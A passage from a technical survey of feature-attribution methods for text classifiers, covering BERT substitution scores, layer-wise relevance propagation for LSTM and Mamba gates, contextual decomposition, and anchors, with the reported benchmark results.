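In the sum, the first factor is the classifier's probability of class $y$ with the alternative $\tilde{x}_i$ in position $i$. The second is BERT's probability of that alternative given the rest of the sentence, and $V$ is the vocabulary. The sum is thus a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities. The word's score is the log-odds, $\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$, for the original sentence minus the log-odds for this average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues skip alternatives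 that BERT gives a probability below $10^{-5}$. This leaves an average of 791 alternatives per word, or almost 16,000 classifier runs for a 20-word sentence.

The score now compares a word with the words a writer might have used instead. In a negative review, "bit" softened "disappointing", an effect that zeroing missed. It received a negative score because stronger alternatives such as "very" would have made the review more negative. In "This movie is not bad", likely alternatives to "bad" include "good" and "funny", which would turn the sentence into criticism. "Bad" would therefore get a high positive score, which is reasonable if the score means "better than the usual words after 'not'".

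Kim and colleagues applied the method to an LSTM, a convolutional network and a BERT classifier for film reviews, and to another LSTM for SNLI. On film reviews, their method gave words that people had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, while zeroing gave them 0.175. They also ran a deletion test like the one for images, replacing the highest-scoring words with samples from BERT. The area under the probability curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for zeroing.

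Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, object that BERT's most likely alternative is often the word that was there before. This happened for about 49%, 60% and 65% of words in their three datasets. If BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$, and the classifier's average probability for the other alternatives is $p'$, substitution lowers the class probability by

$$p-\big(qp+(1-q)p'\big)=(1-q)(p-p')$$

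In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Substitution can therefore lower the class probability by at most 0.0003, however much the classifier depends on the word. Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer three times, and the score of "hot" stayed near zero each time.

As with image inpainting, such a score measures how much "hot" adds to "air balloons", not whether the classifier uses the word.

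Pham and colleagues also show that the deletion test favours whichever method alters the text in the same way as the test does. These are their results for film reviews (SST-2) and a version of SNLI (e-SNLI), with lower values better:

| Source of the word scores | SST-2, test deletes words | SST-2, test uses BERT | e-SNLI, test deletes words | e-SNLI, test uses BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution by BERT | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |
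| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |
| Zeroing | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |

Scoring words by substituting them with BERT does best when the test also uses BERT and worst when the test deletes words. To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues removed the top-scoring words from the whole film-review dataset and trained new classifiers on what was left. If the scores are good, the new classifiers should do badly. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% using the scores from deletion and to 76.2% using those from substitution. The difference between these two results was the only statistically significant one in six such comparisons, so they found no evidence that substitution is better.

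One reason may be that deleting a single word does little damage to begin with. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 16.4 to 25.7 points on LIME's copies, which lack about half their words. Using BERT to fill these larger gaps gave LIME a slight but consistent advantage in the retraining tests, though its top words agreed no better with the words people had marked as important.

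Pham and colleagues tested only BERT classifiers. A recurrent network might be more sensitive to a missing word, so their measurements are less likely to hold for LSTMs than their argument about predictable words.

### Training on incomplete texts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that unfamiliar inputs are a problem because of what people expect from an explanation. Replacing a word does cause any resulting change in a trained network's output, but people also take the word's score to reflect what the network learned from its training data. For an input unlike anything in those data, the output depends largely on the network's random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned"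 because they convey something other than what people think they do.

One example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Its explanations score each word by comparing the model's output for that word with its output for a mask token, which never appeared during that training. If the model gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive and happens to give the mask token 0.5, "good" gets a score of 0.45. The same model trained from another random start might give the mask token 0.9, which would lower the score to 0.05, although both versions learned the same thing about "good".

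Hase and colleagues propose getting models used to incomplete texts through a method they call Counterfactual Training. For each training example, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. In experiments with two transformer models, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. The choice of replacement for the missing words also mattered, but much less.

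A model trained this way learns how likely each label is given the remaining words, which is close to what explanation by removal needs. But some training examples are odd. If only "bad" remains of "This movie is not bad", it is still labelled positive, and only the many negative reviews containing "bad" outweigh it. Feng and colleagues did nearly the opposite by training models to be unsure about reduced texts. This makes sense for fragments that carry no useful information, but a classifier should still be fairly confident about one like "dreadful".

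Hase and colleagues used their retrained models to search for the small set of words that best preserves a prediction, and for the set whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. With the same computing budget for every method, LIME, anchors and integrated gradients did not consistently beat a random search, and only Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues developed, did. Parallel Local Search looks directly for sets that score well on the test, so its success shows that the other methods missed better sets, but not that its explanations are more faithful in other respects.

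Counterfactual Training could also work for an LSTM, but it produces a new network. People who need to explain a classifier that is already in use, or one they can reach only through a web interface, can't retrain it.

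## How well do word scores match what a recurrent network computes?

Removing a word means running the network on a different text. Someone with access to the network's weights can instead run the original text once and trace the class score back to the words. These methods aren't model-agnostic, but their word scores are a useful comparison for perturbation scores. In 2018 and 2019, two research groups tested both kinds of method on recurrent networks, using tasks where they knew at least roughly which inputs should matter.

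### Tracing the score back to the words

The simplest of these methods is gradient × input. It multiplies each entry of a word's embedding by the gradient of the class score with respect to that entry, and adds up the products. For word $t$ and raw class score $f_c$, this is

$$R_t=(\nabla_{x_t}f_c)^\top x_t$$

If the class score were a weighted sum of embedding entries, $R_t$ would equal the drop in the class score when the word is zeroed. One forward and one backward pass give all the word scores, whereas zeroing the words of a 20-word sentence one at a time takes 21 forward passes. An older variant uses only the length of the gradient. Its scores are never negative, so they can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

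Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, dates from 2015 and was first used on image networks. It takes the class score as the "relevance" of the output neuron and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. If neuron $j$ computes the sum $z_j=\sum_i z_iw_{ij}+b_j$, each neuron $i$ that feeds it receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

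The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by values close to zero. Relevance passes unchanged through functions such as tanh. Total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the constants $b_j$ and $\epsilon$ absorb. LRP is a family of such propagation rules, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) stresses that the choice of rule for each layer needs justification.

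Contextual decomposition comes from Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*. It works only on LSTMs and scores phrases as well as words. For a chosen phrase, it splits the output state at every step into two parts, $h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ involves other words. The phrase's score for class $c$ is $w_c\cdot\beta_T$, the class weights applied to its part of the final state. To split a tanh of two terms, the method averages over both orders of adding them:

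$$L(y_1)=\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1)+\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big]$$

This is the Shapley value of $y_1$ within a single neuron. The table applies four methods to a neuron that computes $\tanh(1+2)=0.995$.

| Method | First input (1) | Second input (2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0.031 | 0.233 | 0.264 |
| Gradient × input | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| LRP | 0.332 | 0.663 | 0.995 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.396 | 0.599 | 0.995 |

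The neuron is close to its maximum of 1, where tanh is almost flat, so gradient × input gives both inputs scores near zero. LRP and contextual decomposition split the whole output between the inputs, but in different ways because they follow different conventions.

Contextual decomposition, Murdoch and colleagues' method, expands each product of two quantities in an LSTM into a sum of terms. A term counts towards a phrase's score only if nothing in it comes from other words, so the score excludes interactions between the phrase and its surroundings. In "used to be my favorite", the method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative.

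Murdoch and colleagues also compared the LSTM's word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and 0.34 to 0.56 for the other methods. These correlations are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the linear classifier ignores word order and the LSTM doesn't. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that contextual decomposition only approximates a word's effect.

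### Dividing credit between a gate and a signal

The LRP formula above covers sums, but an LSTM also multiplies signals by gates. In the running example, the old memory entry is 0.6, the forget gate is 0.5, the input gate is 0.9 and the candidate value is −1, so the new entry is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. If the class score equals this new entry, LRP gives 0.3 to the old memory's product and −0.9 to the candidate's product. It still has to divide the −0.9 between the input gate and the candidate.

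Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared four rules for this. With $z_g$ for the gate, $z_s$ for the signal and $R_p$ for the relevance of their product, they give these results:

| Rule | Share of the gate | Gate receives | Signal receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | $0$ | 0 | −0.9 |
| Half each | $\tfrac12 R_p$ | −0.45 | −0.45 |
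| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_p$ | −0.43 | −0.47 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R_p$ | 8.1 | −9.0 |

All four conserve the total of −0.9. The proportional rule produces large values of opposite sign because it divides by 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. In practice, it needs a stabilising term in the denominator.

The choice affects the word scores because the gate's share is passed on to the current word and the earlier words that set the gate. Under the signal-takes-all rule, a word gets no credit for opening or closing a gate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) defends this rule by arguing that gates are meant to control information, not to be information. It also gives a mathematical argument, which divides a product's relevance by comparing the actual values with the nearest point at which the product is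 zero. A gate between 0 and 1 never reaches zero, so that point has the same gate value and a signal of zero. Only the signal differs from its actual value, so it receives all the relevance. The argument is exact if the signal is linear, but only approximate for the tanh in a standard LSTM.

The rule can still assign relevance to negation, because "not" also changes the candidate values. In 213 two-word phrases such as "not good" that a sentiment LSTM classified as negative, the negation received an average relevance of 2.5 towards that class and the positive word received −1.4. In "very good", which was classified as very positive, the intensifier received 1.1 and the sentiment word 4.5.

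Forget gates also reduce the relevance of early words. In a simplified LSTM, the relevance of a word's contribution to the memory is multiplied by every later forget gate, so it shrinks exponentially unless those gates are close to 1. This decay is correct if the network has forgotten the word. To prevent it, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose LSTMs whose forget gate is always 1 and whose candidate values are always positive. These networks are easier to explain, but they don't compute the same thing as a standard LSTM.

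Du and colleagues build forgetting directly into their word scores. Their method, REAT, describes the output state as a total that partly fades at each step, with $\alpha_t$ as the share that remains. Word $t$ adds the amount $u_t=h_t-\alpha_t\odot h_{t-1}$ to the total. Its score is the part of this amount that survives the later fading, multiplied by the class weights:

$$S(x_t)=W_c\,\big(\alpha_T\odot\cdots\odot\alpha_{t+2}\odot\alpha_{t+1}\odot u_t\big)$$

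If an entry moves from 0.5 to 0.7 and $\alpha_t$ is 0.8, the word has added $0.7 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. Two more words, each with $\alpha = 0.9$, reduce this contribution to $0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.243$. The formula is exact for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with a single state. For an LSTM, Du and colleagues approximate $\alpha_t$ by $f_to_t/o_{t-1}$, which can exceed 1, so evidence may appear to grow with time.

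A phrase's score in REAT is the sum of its words' scores. Each word's score depends on the network's state before that word, so in "not dislike" the score of "dislike" includes its interaction with "not". Murdoch and Szlam's earlier cell decomposition is similar, but it tracks how much of the memory remains at the end.

### Arithmetic with known answers

Nobody knows the correct word scores for a real review, so Arras, Osman and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers. Each step of the input has two entries. At two random steps, the first entry holds one of these numbers. At every other step, the first entry is zero and the second holds an irrelevant number. If the task is 0.8 − 0.6, the correct scores are 0.8 and −0.6 at those two steps and zero elsewhere.

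An LSTM with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters can solve either task. The researchers trained 50 of these networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps, then explained their outputs on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The networks' mean squared error was below 0.0001. The table shows how well the attributions correlated with the two numbers and what share of the total attribution fell on their positions, averaged over the 50 networks. For subtraction, the ideal correlation with the second number is −1.

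| Method | Addition: first, second | Addition: share | Subtraction: first, second | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98.3% |
| Zeroing | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25.4% |
| LRP, signal takes all | 1.00, 1.00 | 100.0% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99.3% |
| LRP, half each | 0.29, 0.51 | 54.1% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42.3% |
| LRP, absolute | 0.07, 0.12 | 18.0% | 0.01, −0.23 | 15.1% |
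| LRP, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 18.1% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15.0% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.9% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49.4% |

LRP with the signal-takes-all rule did best overall, closely followed by gradient × input. An attribution spread evenly over all steps would place about 15% on the two positions, and the absolute and proportional rules placed close to that. This is good evidence against both rules, since a method that can't explain a one-cell LSTM is unlikely to be reliable on a larger one.

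Subtraction is harder because the network has to treat the first number differently from the second. Arras, Osman and colleagues think zeroing fails because every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, so the network "gets confused" when one is missing. Zeroing correctly measures how the output changes on the altered sequence, but that change reveals little about how the network subtracts. They suspect that gates close to 0 or 1 make contextual decomposition's approximations inaccurate. The method's results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for the first number's correlation.

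The correct answer in both tasks is linear in the two numbers, which suits gradient × input. The test therefore can't measure how well a method divides credit between interacting words. Arras, Osman and colleagues present the test as a minimum requirement.

### Deleting words from film reviews

The same researchers also used the bidirectional LSTM from Li and colleagues' earlier work, which rates film reviews on five levels and classified 46.3% of sentences correctly. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences with at least ten words, in order of the words' scores for the correct class. They began with the highest score in correctly classified sentences, which should lower accuracy, and with the lowest in misclassified ones, which should raise it. In this table, 0 is the result of deleting random words and 100 is the result of using zeroing scores based on probabilities.

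| Method | Correct sentences, highest first | Misclassified sentences, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Zeroing, raw class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient length, squared | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |

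Zeroing had an advantage because its scores come from almost the same edit as the test. Deletion and zeroing differ slightly but gave similar results here. Arras, Osman and colleagues acknowledge the advantage and therefore use zeroing as the upper reference point. Pham and colleagues later found the same advantage with transformers.

LRP's 97 is more informative than zeroing's 100 because LRP never ran the network on a shortened sentence. The gap is large on misclassified sentences because correcting a label requires the right class to score higher than the others, and LRP explained only the raw score of one class, whereas a probability depends on all of them. Zeroing based on that raw score did no better than LRP.

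Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found much the same order in a version of this test with up to five deletions. The three rules that give relevance to the gates were again close to random.

LRP also helped examine individual errors. The classifier rated "never a must-see film" very positive, and the relevance map showed that "never" had little effect. The classifier did take the negation into account in "neither a must-see film".

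### Spliced documents and distant verbs

Poerner and colleagues tested which word a method scores highest. In their first test, they shuffled sentences from Yelp reviews or from posts to 20 internet newsgroups and joined them ten at a time into new documents. If a network classified a document as "electronics", the highest-scoring word should come from a post about electronics.

Their second test used the networks that predict whether an upcoming verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the correct answer depends on "link", not on the nearer noun "editor". When the network's prediction is right, a method scores a hit if it ranks the subject first.

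These are the percentages of hits for some of the methods and networks. LRP and DeepLIFT used the signal-takes-all rule for gates.

| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Subject, GRU | Subject, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 70 | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 27 |
| Gradient length | 67 | 45 | 25 | 79 | 48 | 63 |
| Gradient × input | 81 | 79 | 59 | 89 | 81 | 73 |
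| Zeroing, one word | 74 | 78 | 60 | 82 | 91 | 86 |
| Zeroing, seven words | 93 | 78 | 74 | 84 | 64 | 63 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 75 | 77 | – | 84 | 86 |
| LRP | 91 | 82 | 79 | 89 | 90 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 94 | 82 | 78 | 89 | 91 | 85 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 85 | 83 | 89 | 62 | 67 |

LIMSSE, the variant of LIME that runs the network on short extracts, did best on most of the spliced documents. On the subject-verb agreement test, it was no better than always choosing the word just before the verb, which is right 66% of the time. Its extracts are often too short to include both the verb and a distant subject. LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent across both tests.

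Zeroing more words at once improved the hit rate in the newsgroup test but lowered it in the agreement test. Newsgroup posts contain several words that point to the same topic, so removing just one changes little. On the LSTM, zeroing seven neighbouring words instead of one raised the hit rate from 60% to 74%. Agreement usually depends on one word, and the wider window lowered the rate from 86% to 63% because it also gave credit to the subject's neighbours.

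Gradient × input is good enough for the convolutional network, where its hit rate on the newsgroups equals LRP's. Theory predicts this, because the two methods are equivalent for networks that use only sums and the function that sets negative values to zero. Gates and tanh break this equivalence, and on the LSTM, gradient × input fell 20 points behind LRP. Poerner and colleagues had assumed that flat stretches of tanh caused this gap, but integrated gradients, which should correct for them, reached only 60%. They suggest that integrated gradients may need finer steps. On a quasi-recurrent LSTM, which combines convolution with simple gates, gradient × input found the subject in 56% of cases and LRP in 91%.

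Both tests have imperfect answer keys. A positive review may contain a negative sentence. Half or more of the words in a spliced Yelp document typically belong to the predicted class, which explains why random choice scores 70%. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb, but choosing it counts as a miss.

Human labels wouldn't solve this problem. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network could easily learn it as a sign of electronics. LRP marked the name as relevant, but a human annotator did not.

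### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

Both studies support LRP with the signal-takes-all rule, but their results differ on gradient × input and on zeroing. Gradient × input was nearly perfect on arithmetic and mediocre on real text. A one-cell LSTM that adds two numbers behaves almost linearly, whereas a text classifier has many cells and a far less regular response.

Zeroing appeared to work very well when Arras, Osman and colleagues tested it by deleting words, because the test repeated zeroing's own procedure. It did poorly on subtraction, where the altered sequence was unlike any in training, and on newsgroup documents, where many words were redundant. It did well on agreement, where neither problem was severe. How well zeroing does depends more on the task than on the network.

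The studies also measured different things. The correlations in the arithmetic test check the size and sign of every score, but only for a tiny network and a linear rule. Deletion shows whether the scores identify words that a real classifier is sensitive to. The two tests by Poerner and colleagues use full sentences but consider only the top-ranked word, so a method could pass even if all its other scores were wrong. Those tests didn't include contextual decomposition, and Arras and colleagues excluded methods based on sampling, such as LIMSSE, so neither study directly compares contextual decomposition with LIMSSE.

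### Mamba and other newer designs

Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, updates its memory with a formula much like the LSTM's:

$$h_t=\bar A_th_{t-1}+\bar B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t$$

Here $\bar A_t$ acts like a forget gate and $\bar B_t$ like an input gate, and both depend on the input. Each block then multiplies the result by another gate. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) showed in *MambaLRP* that gradient × input creates or destroys relevance in three places.

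Gradient × input scores don't add up to the output in three parts of Mamba. The first is the activation function, $y=x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x=2$ the output is 1.76, but gradient × input gives 2.18. The second is the memory update, where the gradient also flows through $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$. The third is the gate that multiplies two signals. For a product $y=z_Az_B$, gradient × input gives each factor a relevance of $y$, so the total is $2y$.

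MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$, $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants in the backward pass. For the memory update, this amounts to the signal-takes-all rule. At the additional gate, MambaLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors. It then computes ordinary gradient × input, so an explanation takes about as long as it would without these changes. In one comparison, it took 0.4 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for integrated gradients.

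To test MambaLRP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed words or image patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. They then measured the area between the two curves of the class score, where higher values are better. On short biographies of medical staff, a Mamba model with 130 million parameters scored 0.20 with gradient × input, 1.30 with integrated gradients and 3.91 with MambaLRP. On ImageNet, a vision version scored −0.02, 1.22 and 4.72 with the same three methods. The gains are large, but this is again a removal test, with no known correct answers to check the relevance scores against.

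The treatment of the memory update mattered most. Without it, the ImageNet score fell to 0.14. For the further gate, dividing the relevance in half scored 4.72, while giving it all to the memory's output scored 3.59. Dividing in half did badly in the LSTM studies, but those used the rule for every gate, including the ones that control the memory. Also, unlike LSTM gates, Mamba's further gate can be zero, negative or larger than 1, so the argument that only the signal can bring the product to zero doesn't apply.

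MambaLRP also revealed a case where a model probably took a correct answer from the wrong part of the text. The model had to find a passkey, 6300, in a long text that also contained the instruction "Pass the key to room 6300". It produced the correct number, but MambaLRP assigned the relevance to the room number. Changing the room number and running the model again would test this directly.

The same question about multipliers arises in transformers, where attention weights multiply the content taken from other words. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), some LRP variants hold these weights fixed and others pass relevance through them. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies LRP to large language models, also by modifying gradient × input.

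LSTMs still appear in work on other kinds of data. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026), on networks that process changing graphs, defines relevance for each layer inside an LSTM cell. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), on predicting when equipment will fail, leaves out the detailed rules and distributes relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the weights. That shortcut ignores the gates and the input values, so each hidden unit's relevance goes to the input features in the same proportions for every example.

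Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to carry over to other models with multiplicative gates, such as RWKV. xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, would need a separate test of which rule to use, because some of its gates are exponential and can exceed 1.

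## When is a short rule enough to explain one prediction?

Word scores and heat maps describe one input and don't show whether the same evidence would have the same effect in another. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from an LSTM that classifies the sentiment of short texts. LIME accurately gave "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", but applying that weight to a sentence with "not good" would be misleading, because the word doesn't have the same effect there.

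They instead propose a rule called an anchor. An anchor is a set of input parts for which the prediction almost always stays the same when the method keeps those parts and perturbs the rest. For this sentence, the anchor is {not, bad}, which can be read as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the network returns 'positive'".

### Precision and coverage

Let $f(x)$ be the label of the input $x$, and let $D$ be a distribution of perturbed copies of $x$. A rule $A$ lists parts of $x$, with $A(z)=1$ if the copy $z$ still contains all of them and 0 if it doesn't. Two numbers describe the rule:

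$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\big],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big]$$

Of the perturbed copies that satisfy a rule, the share that receive the original label is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy it. An anchor must have a precision of at least $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95, and they prefer the anchor with the highest coverage.

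Suppose a model returns "positive" if a text contains both "not" and "bad", and "negative" otherwise. Each word outside the rule has a one-half chance of giving way to a neutral placeholder. These are the values of some rules for "This movie is not bad":

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/4 | 1 |
| {movie} | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {not} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {not, bad} | 1 | 1/4 |
| {movie, not, bad} | 1 | 1/8 |

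Under the empty rule, "not" and "bad" both remain in one copy out of four. If the rule fixes "not", the label depends only on whether "bad" remains, and fixing both words guarantees the label. Adding "movie" halves the coverage without changing the precision, so {not, bad} is the better anchor. LIME gave the two words equal coefficients for this model, which didn't show that the label requires both.

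An anchor is a sufficient condition, so a part it leaves out may still matter. In the photograph of two dogs, where either face is enough for the label "dog", {left face} and {right face} each have a precision of 1. The search returns one of them, so the other face looks irrelevant.

The coverage in the table is also a poor guide to real reviews. With coin-flip replacement, any two-word rule has a coverage of 1/4, whether the words are common or rare. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, define coverage as the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor. That figure is more useful for estimating how often the rule will apply, but it requires a collection of documents.

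### Searching for the rule

A sentence of 20 words has over a million possible rules, and the search can only estimate the precision of each one by running the network. Ribeiro and colleagues build rules up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty rule.
2. Extend each current rule by one more part of the input, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of these candidates and keep the ten best.
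4. If a kept candidate is an anchor and has higher coverage than any anchor found so far, store it.
5. Discard candidates whose coverage is no higher than the stored anchor's, and return to step 2 until none remain.

The search keeps ten rules instead of one, a method called beam search, so that one bad early choice doesn't spoil everything after it. Step 5 is safe because a rule's coverage can only fall as the rule grows. In the example, the first round keeps all five single words and the second finds {not, bad}. The search then stops because every rule of three words has a coverage of 1/8.

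Step 3 uses most of the computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, here the candidate rules, whose average rewards are unknown. To try a rule, the algorithm draws one perturbed copy that satisfies it and runs the network on that copy. The reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 otherwise.

An algorithm from 2013 called KL-LUCB decides which candidates to sample. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the precision of each. To find the single best candidate, it repeatedly samples two of them, the one with the highest average so far and the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ above the leader's lower bound. Poor candidates drop out after a few samples, and most runs of the network go to close contests. The chosen rule $A$ then satisfies

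$$P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge \mathrm{prec}(A^*)-\epsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $A^*$ is the candidate with the highest true precision. A variant with the same kind of guarantee picks the best ten. The 2018 settings are $\epsilon=0.1$ and an error probability of $\delta=0.05$.

The best candidate may not be an anchor, so the search keeps sampling it until the lower bound on its precision is above 0.95 or the upper bound is below 0.95. Even a perfect rule needs at least 59 samples for 95% confidence, because a rule with a true precision of exactly 0.95 would pass 59 in a row almost 5% of the time, and would pass a shorter run more often. If the true precision is very close to 0.95, the search can need a very large number of samples, and the user may have to set a maximum.

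The search always ends, because the rule that keeps the whole input is an anchor with a precision of 1. Explanations in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the released code looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage. An earlier version of the method, described in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also looked for the shortest anchor. With coin-flip replacement, the shortest anchor also has the highest coverage, since each extra word halves the coverage.

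### Questions about bananas and a beagle under water

Very short anchors can show that a network ignores most of its input. The 2016 paper examined a network that answers questions about a picture, using convolutional layers for the picture and an LSTM for the question. For one picture, the anchor was the single word "What". The network answered "banana" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about a moustache, the ground or a bed. Feng and colleagues later found much the same weakness by deleting words.

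Other anchors suggested that the model was using appropriate evidence. A recurrent translation network must translate "this" into Portuguese as "esta", "este" or "isso", depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. The anchor for "esta" in "This is the question we must address" was {This, is, question}, which includes the noun whose feminine gender in Portuguese determines the translation. These are selected examples of what anchors can reveal, so they don't show how often anchors are this informative.

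For images, a rule is a set of superpixels. The method keeps those superpixels and covers the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain why Inception-V3 labelled a photograph "beagle". The rule, or anchor, consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% probability for some composites that placed these parts under water, in the sky or on a human body. It could therefore make the prediction without the legs or a plausible setting. An anchor for a zebra likewise left out the head and some of the legs.

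The 2016 paper claims, without testing it, that laying a picture over the free superpixels gives more robust explanations than hiding them with grey or dark patches. This seems plausible, since a rule that holds across many backgrounds can't depend on the network's response to one shade of grey. But the overlaid pictures can also affect the prediction. If one of them contains a cat, the network may predict "cat" although the dog's head is still in view, and the search will then add more of the dog to the anchor. The size of an anchor therefore depends partly on which pictures are used. Ribeiro and colleagues call this distribution of overlaid images "quite unrealistic" and say that it doesn't allow comparisons between explanations of different images.

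The open-source library Alibi can also replace a superpixel with its mean colour, according to the library's documentation, Seldon's *Anchors*. This carries the opposite risk, because the network may still recognise an object from its remaining outline, which the rule doesn't mention, and the anchor is then too small.

### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues measured how well anchors carry over to new cases using tabular data, not images or text. The datasets covered incomes (adult), rearrests of former prisoners (rcdv) and loans (lending). Alongside a smaller study with people, they used a program to simulate the user. The program took the explanation of one row and tried to predict the model's output for every row of a separate test set.

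The program applied an anchor only to rows that satisfied it. For LIME, it played two kinds of user. A naive one applied the linear formula to every row. A careful one made a prediction only when the formula gave a probability above some threshold, which the researchers tuned until the precision matched that of anchors. These are the results for a neural network with two layers of 50 units:

| Dataset | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME user | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, careful LIME user |
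|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| rcdv | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| lending | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Two other types of model gave similar precisions. Over all nine combinations, anchors were right in 93% to nearly 100% of the cases they covered, while the naive LIME user was right in 66% to 81%. Anchors covered more rows than the careful LIME user in only four of the nine combinations. However, nobody could be that careful in practice, because the researchers tuned the threshold on the test set itself, and the right value ranged from 67% to 91%.

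At 1.1% coverage, a typical anchor applies to about one person in 90. A few well-chosen anchors together can cover many more cases. On the rearrest data, a single anchor for another model, a set of boosted decision trees, covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half.

These results are good evidence for tables but weak evidence for other kinds of data. To perturb a row, the method keeps the columns named in the rule and copies the others from a real row. The perturbed rows look much like the test rows, so a rule's precision on them should also hold for new people. Perturbed images and text can look very different from real ones, such as a photograph of a dog under water or a sentence full of placeholders, so a rule's precision on them may not hold for new photographs or reviews.

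### The paper's words and the code's placeholder

For text, the 2018 paper describes replacing each free word with a random word of the same part of speech, choosing similar words more often, so the copies are coherent sentences of the original length. Lopardo and colleagues found that the official code instead replaces free words with the token "UNK", for "unknown word", by default. They also found that the release didn't include the paper's method, though it did offer replacement by BERT. Alibi supports all three methods.

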